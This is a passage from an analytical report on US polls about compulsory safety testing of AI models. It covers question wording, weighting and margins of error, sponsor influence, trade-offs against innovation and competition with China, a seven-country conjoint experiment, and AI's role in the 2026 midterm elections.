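| AI Policy Institute | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| Verasight | 89% | 11% | Not offered | 89% |
| Institute for Family Studies | 82% | 4% | 14% | 95% |

The last column shows support as a share of support plus opposition (71 ÷ 84 for the AI Policy Institute). On this measure, the AI Policy Institute's gap with Verasight narrows from 18 points to 4, but its gap with the Institute for Family Studies stays at about 11 points.

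Leaving out undecided respondents assumes that they would split like everyone else. If all 16% who were undecided in the AI Policy Institute's poll had opposed the bill, support would have been 71%, and if all had supported it, 87%. Verasight's question on independent review had no undecided option, although many people might have chosen one. On other questions in the same survey, between 33% and 56% of adults said that they were unsure or didn't know enough, but those questions concerned particular disputes and the industry's own proposals, which are harder to judge than the general idea of a safety review. Verasight's more cautious figure is the 53% who *strongly* supported independent review, since people with no real opinion would be more likely to choose plain "support".

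The three polls' questions also differed in substance, so no calculation can make their results measure the same opinion. The AI Policy Institute described a bill under which companies would test their own models, and gave an argument on each side. Verasight asked about independent reviewers, whom the public tends to prefer, and gave no arguments. The Institute for Family Studies asked about a White House proposal, which may have made Trump's supporters more likely to favor it. Its middle answer was "neutral", and some people who chose it may have understood the proposal and not minded either way.

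### Who answers, and what the margin of error covers

The AI Policy Institute recruits respondents through opt-in web panels, whose members volunteered to take surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited by random selection. This keeps the panel from consisting only of people who sought out surveys, but it doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because many people decline.

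Pollsters correct known imbalances by weighting, which makes some answers count for more than others. Suppose voters under 35 are 20% of the electorate but only 100 of 1,000 respondents. The pollster gives each of them a weight of 2 and each older respondent a weight of 0.89. The result is less precise because it depends more on a small group. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, the weighted poll is as precise as a random sample of about 900 people.

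For a result near 50%, the usual margin of error in percentage points is about 98/√*n*, where *n* is the effective sample size. If pollsters repeated a random survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within that margin of the true figure. With 1,007 people and no weighting, the margin would be 3.1 points. The AI Policy Institute states a margin of 4.2 points, which implies an effective sample of about (98 ÷ 4.2)² ≈ 544 people, so weighting reduced the effective sample size by nearly half.

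That loss varies from poll to poll. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives a margin of 4.7 points for 1,004 likely voters, which implies an effective sample of about 435. Annenberg's stated margin of 3.5 points for 1,330 respondents implies an effective sample of about 790. Fox News (2026) reported a margin of 3 points for 1,002 registered voters, which is about what the formula gives without weighting, although its pollsters did weight the answers. A smaller stated margin may only mean that the pollster left the effect of weighting out of the calculation.

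The margin on a *lead* is larger than the margin on either share, because a voter who switches sides takes a point from one and adds it to the other. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, required review led voluntary review by 65% to 22%. For two shares *p* and *q* from the same question, the margin on the lead is

1.96 × √[(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)/*n*].

With *p* = 0.65, *q* = 0.22 and *n* = 545, the margin of error on the lead is about 7 points. The 43-point lead could therefore plausibly be anything from 36 to 50 points, so chance alone can't explain it.

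The formula doesn't account for ways volunteers may differ from other voters that weighting misses. For example, people who take web surveys may be more comfortable with technology, even after a pollster has weighted the sample to match the electorate's age and education. But this bias would have to be very large to reverse the result. If the panel represented only half of all voters, the other half would have to prefer voluntary review by 43 points just to produce a tie.

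In 2023 the AI Policy Institute checked its method by paying YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and it reports that the results were close. This is reassuring about the institute's fieldwork, but it is weaker evidence that volunteers represent the public, because YouGov also uses an online panel that people choose to join.

### Who pays for the polls

Several of these polls come from organisations that want regulation, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. The Institute for Family Studies used its results to urge the White House to go ahead with vetting and extend it to cover harms to children and families. The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent research, but it announced its January poll of competitive districts by saying that voters "want lawmakers to act".

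A sponsor can influence a poll without inventing anything, by choosing the questions, describing a policy attractively or publicising the best number. The AI Policy Institute told voters that its bill included tests "to ensure these systems cannot be weaponized by bad actors". No test can ensure that, so some respondents may have supported a benefit that the bill could not deliver. The Institute for Family Studies headlined its poll "By 20 to 1", the ratio of 82% in support to 4% opposed. If 6% had been opposed, the ratio would have been less than 14 to 1, although public opinion would have been almost the same.

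Pollsters with no obvious stake in regulation have found support at least as high. Quinnipiac University found 86% support, and Verasight, which paid for its own survey, found 89%. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave people arguments on both sides and then found 79% support for testing certain AI programs. Sponsorship therefore can't explain why majorities favour a requirement.

It could have more effect on the choice between mandatory and voluntary tests. The two polls that offered this choice directly came from the AI Policy Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Their agreement is useful, but a university or commercial pollster asking the same question would provide better evidence.

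No industry group that opposes compulsory testing seems to have published a poll on it. Such a group could ask about a government office that delays useful products, and would probably find less support. It would have reason to publish a favourable result and keep an unfavourable one private, so the lack of a poll is weak evidence that opponents don't expect to win this argument with the public. Anthropic paid for the Massachusetts poll in July, but the company supports laws that require testing.

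### Does support survive the costs?

Mentioning slower innovation doesn't seem to reduce support much. When the AI Policy Institute asked about required and voluntary review without mentioning any drawbacks, 65% chose required review. When another question included a warning that regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation, 68% still chose a formal safety review. After reading that the bill requiring tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71% of voters supported it.

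These questions presented the drawbacks as claims by officials or opponents, so respondents could disbelieve them. Quinnipiac's question was more demanding, because supporting safety standards meant accepting slower development. But many people already think AI is moving too fast, so they may not have seen this as a drawback. None of these questions specified how long the delay would be, or asked people to pay more for the AI services they use.

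Competition with China may be a harder test of public support for safety checks. The AI Policy Institute mentioned the wish to stay ahead of foreign competitors, then asked voters to choose between helping American companies develop AI quickly and reviewing advanced models for serious risks. Voters chose safety review by 69% to 19%. Inquire got a similar result in Iowa and Ohio when it asked about not always being first in the AI race.

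Support was lower when the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries. The institute told respondents that opponents feared American progress would slow while China continued without restrictions. The idea was supported by 55% and opposed by 26%. Among Republicans, 49% supported it and 33% opposed it. Some of that opposition may have come from dislike of foreign influence over American companies, which the institute also mentioned. But when voters were asked about their priorities for AI policy, 71% chose keeping the technology from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Many voters might therefore reconsider their support for compulsory tests if they came to believe that the tests would make the United States lose its lead.

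### Choosing between whole policies

A conjoint experiment can measure trade-offs between a proposal's features better than a single question can. Researchers show people pairs of complete proposals, vary the features at random and work out from thousands of choices how much each feature affects which proposal people choose. People don't have to explain their reasons, and because the features appear in different combinations, researchers can separate the effect of an unpopular feature from that of a popular one.

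*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. After reading about benefits and risks, each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

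Safety had the largest effect. Across all countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The gap between governments and firms was only about 3 points.

These figures slightly understate the preferences, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When both aimed at safety, one won and the other lost, so safety proposals won half the time regardless of what people preferred. If *x* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *x* = 56, so *x* is about 60%. The same calculation gives about 53% for governments over firms.

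Both majorities are much smaller than the one in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where 72% of those who took a side preferred government-led standards to company-led ones. Part of the reason is that people in the experiment had to weigh three features at once. The averages also include countries such as Brazil, where people slightly preferred firms. And the main analysis included people who had failed an attention check. People who choose at random pull every result towards 50%, but the findings held when Lundgren and Tallberg left out those who had failed the check.

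Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety, and they preferred governments to firms. Political ideology made no clear difference to which kinds of regulation people preferred. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which suggests that many people would accept regulation with features they didn't prefer.

The experiment didn't cover testing before release, delays or prices, and it took place before the AI break-ins of 2026. It therefore supports the general finding that people put safety ahead of innovation, but suggests that their preference for government over industry may be weaker than simple polls imply. Researchers could estimate how many weeks of delay people would accept for an independent test by running a similar experiment that varies who tests a model, how long release is delayed and how much more customers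 pay.

### Did AI move votes in November?

After the midterm elections of November 2026, Crowell & Moring cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% answered "crucial" and 33% answered "major". Lau and colleagues thought voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

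AI looks much less important on other measures. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and that AI ranked 11th of 16 topics. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list in a Gallup poll reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). AI and data centres came 10th of 11 in a recent Gallup poll, according to *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) by the Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation. Cato also cites an October poll in which less than 1% of the electorate named them as the most important issue.

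These results are compatible because the questions differ. A voter can call the economy, healthcare, corruption and AI all "crucial", but can name only one most important issue. An issue that voters consider crucial also may not change how they vote. In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, people who rated AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor were more likely to favour the Democratic candidate, but many would probably have voted for a Democrat anyway.

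The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people can oppose for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. A vote against a data centre is therefore poor evidence that the voter wants compulsory safety tests.

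Survey researchers argue in that article that the issue did help Democrats. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. But Democratic candidates had campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked.

CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was mainly a referendum on President Trump, and that economic frustration drove much of the Democratic gain. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also thought AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. A small effect could still matter in a close race, because if AI leads half a percent of voters to switch from one party to the other, the margin moves by one percentage point.

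The election may also influence legislators even if few voters chose a candidate because of AI. Hashim points out that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly while groups that favour safety rules did well, and expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less as a result. A member who already wanted compulsory tests would then risk less by voting for them.
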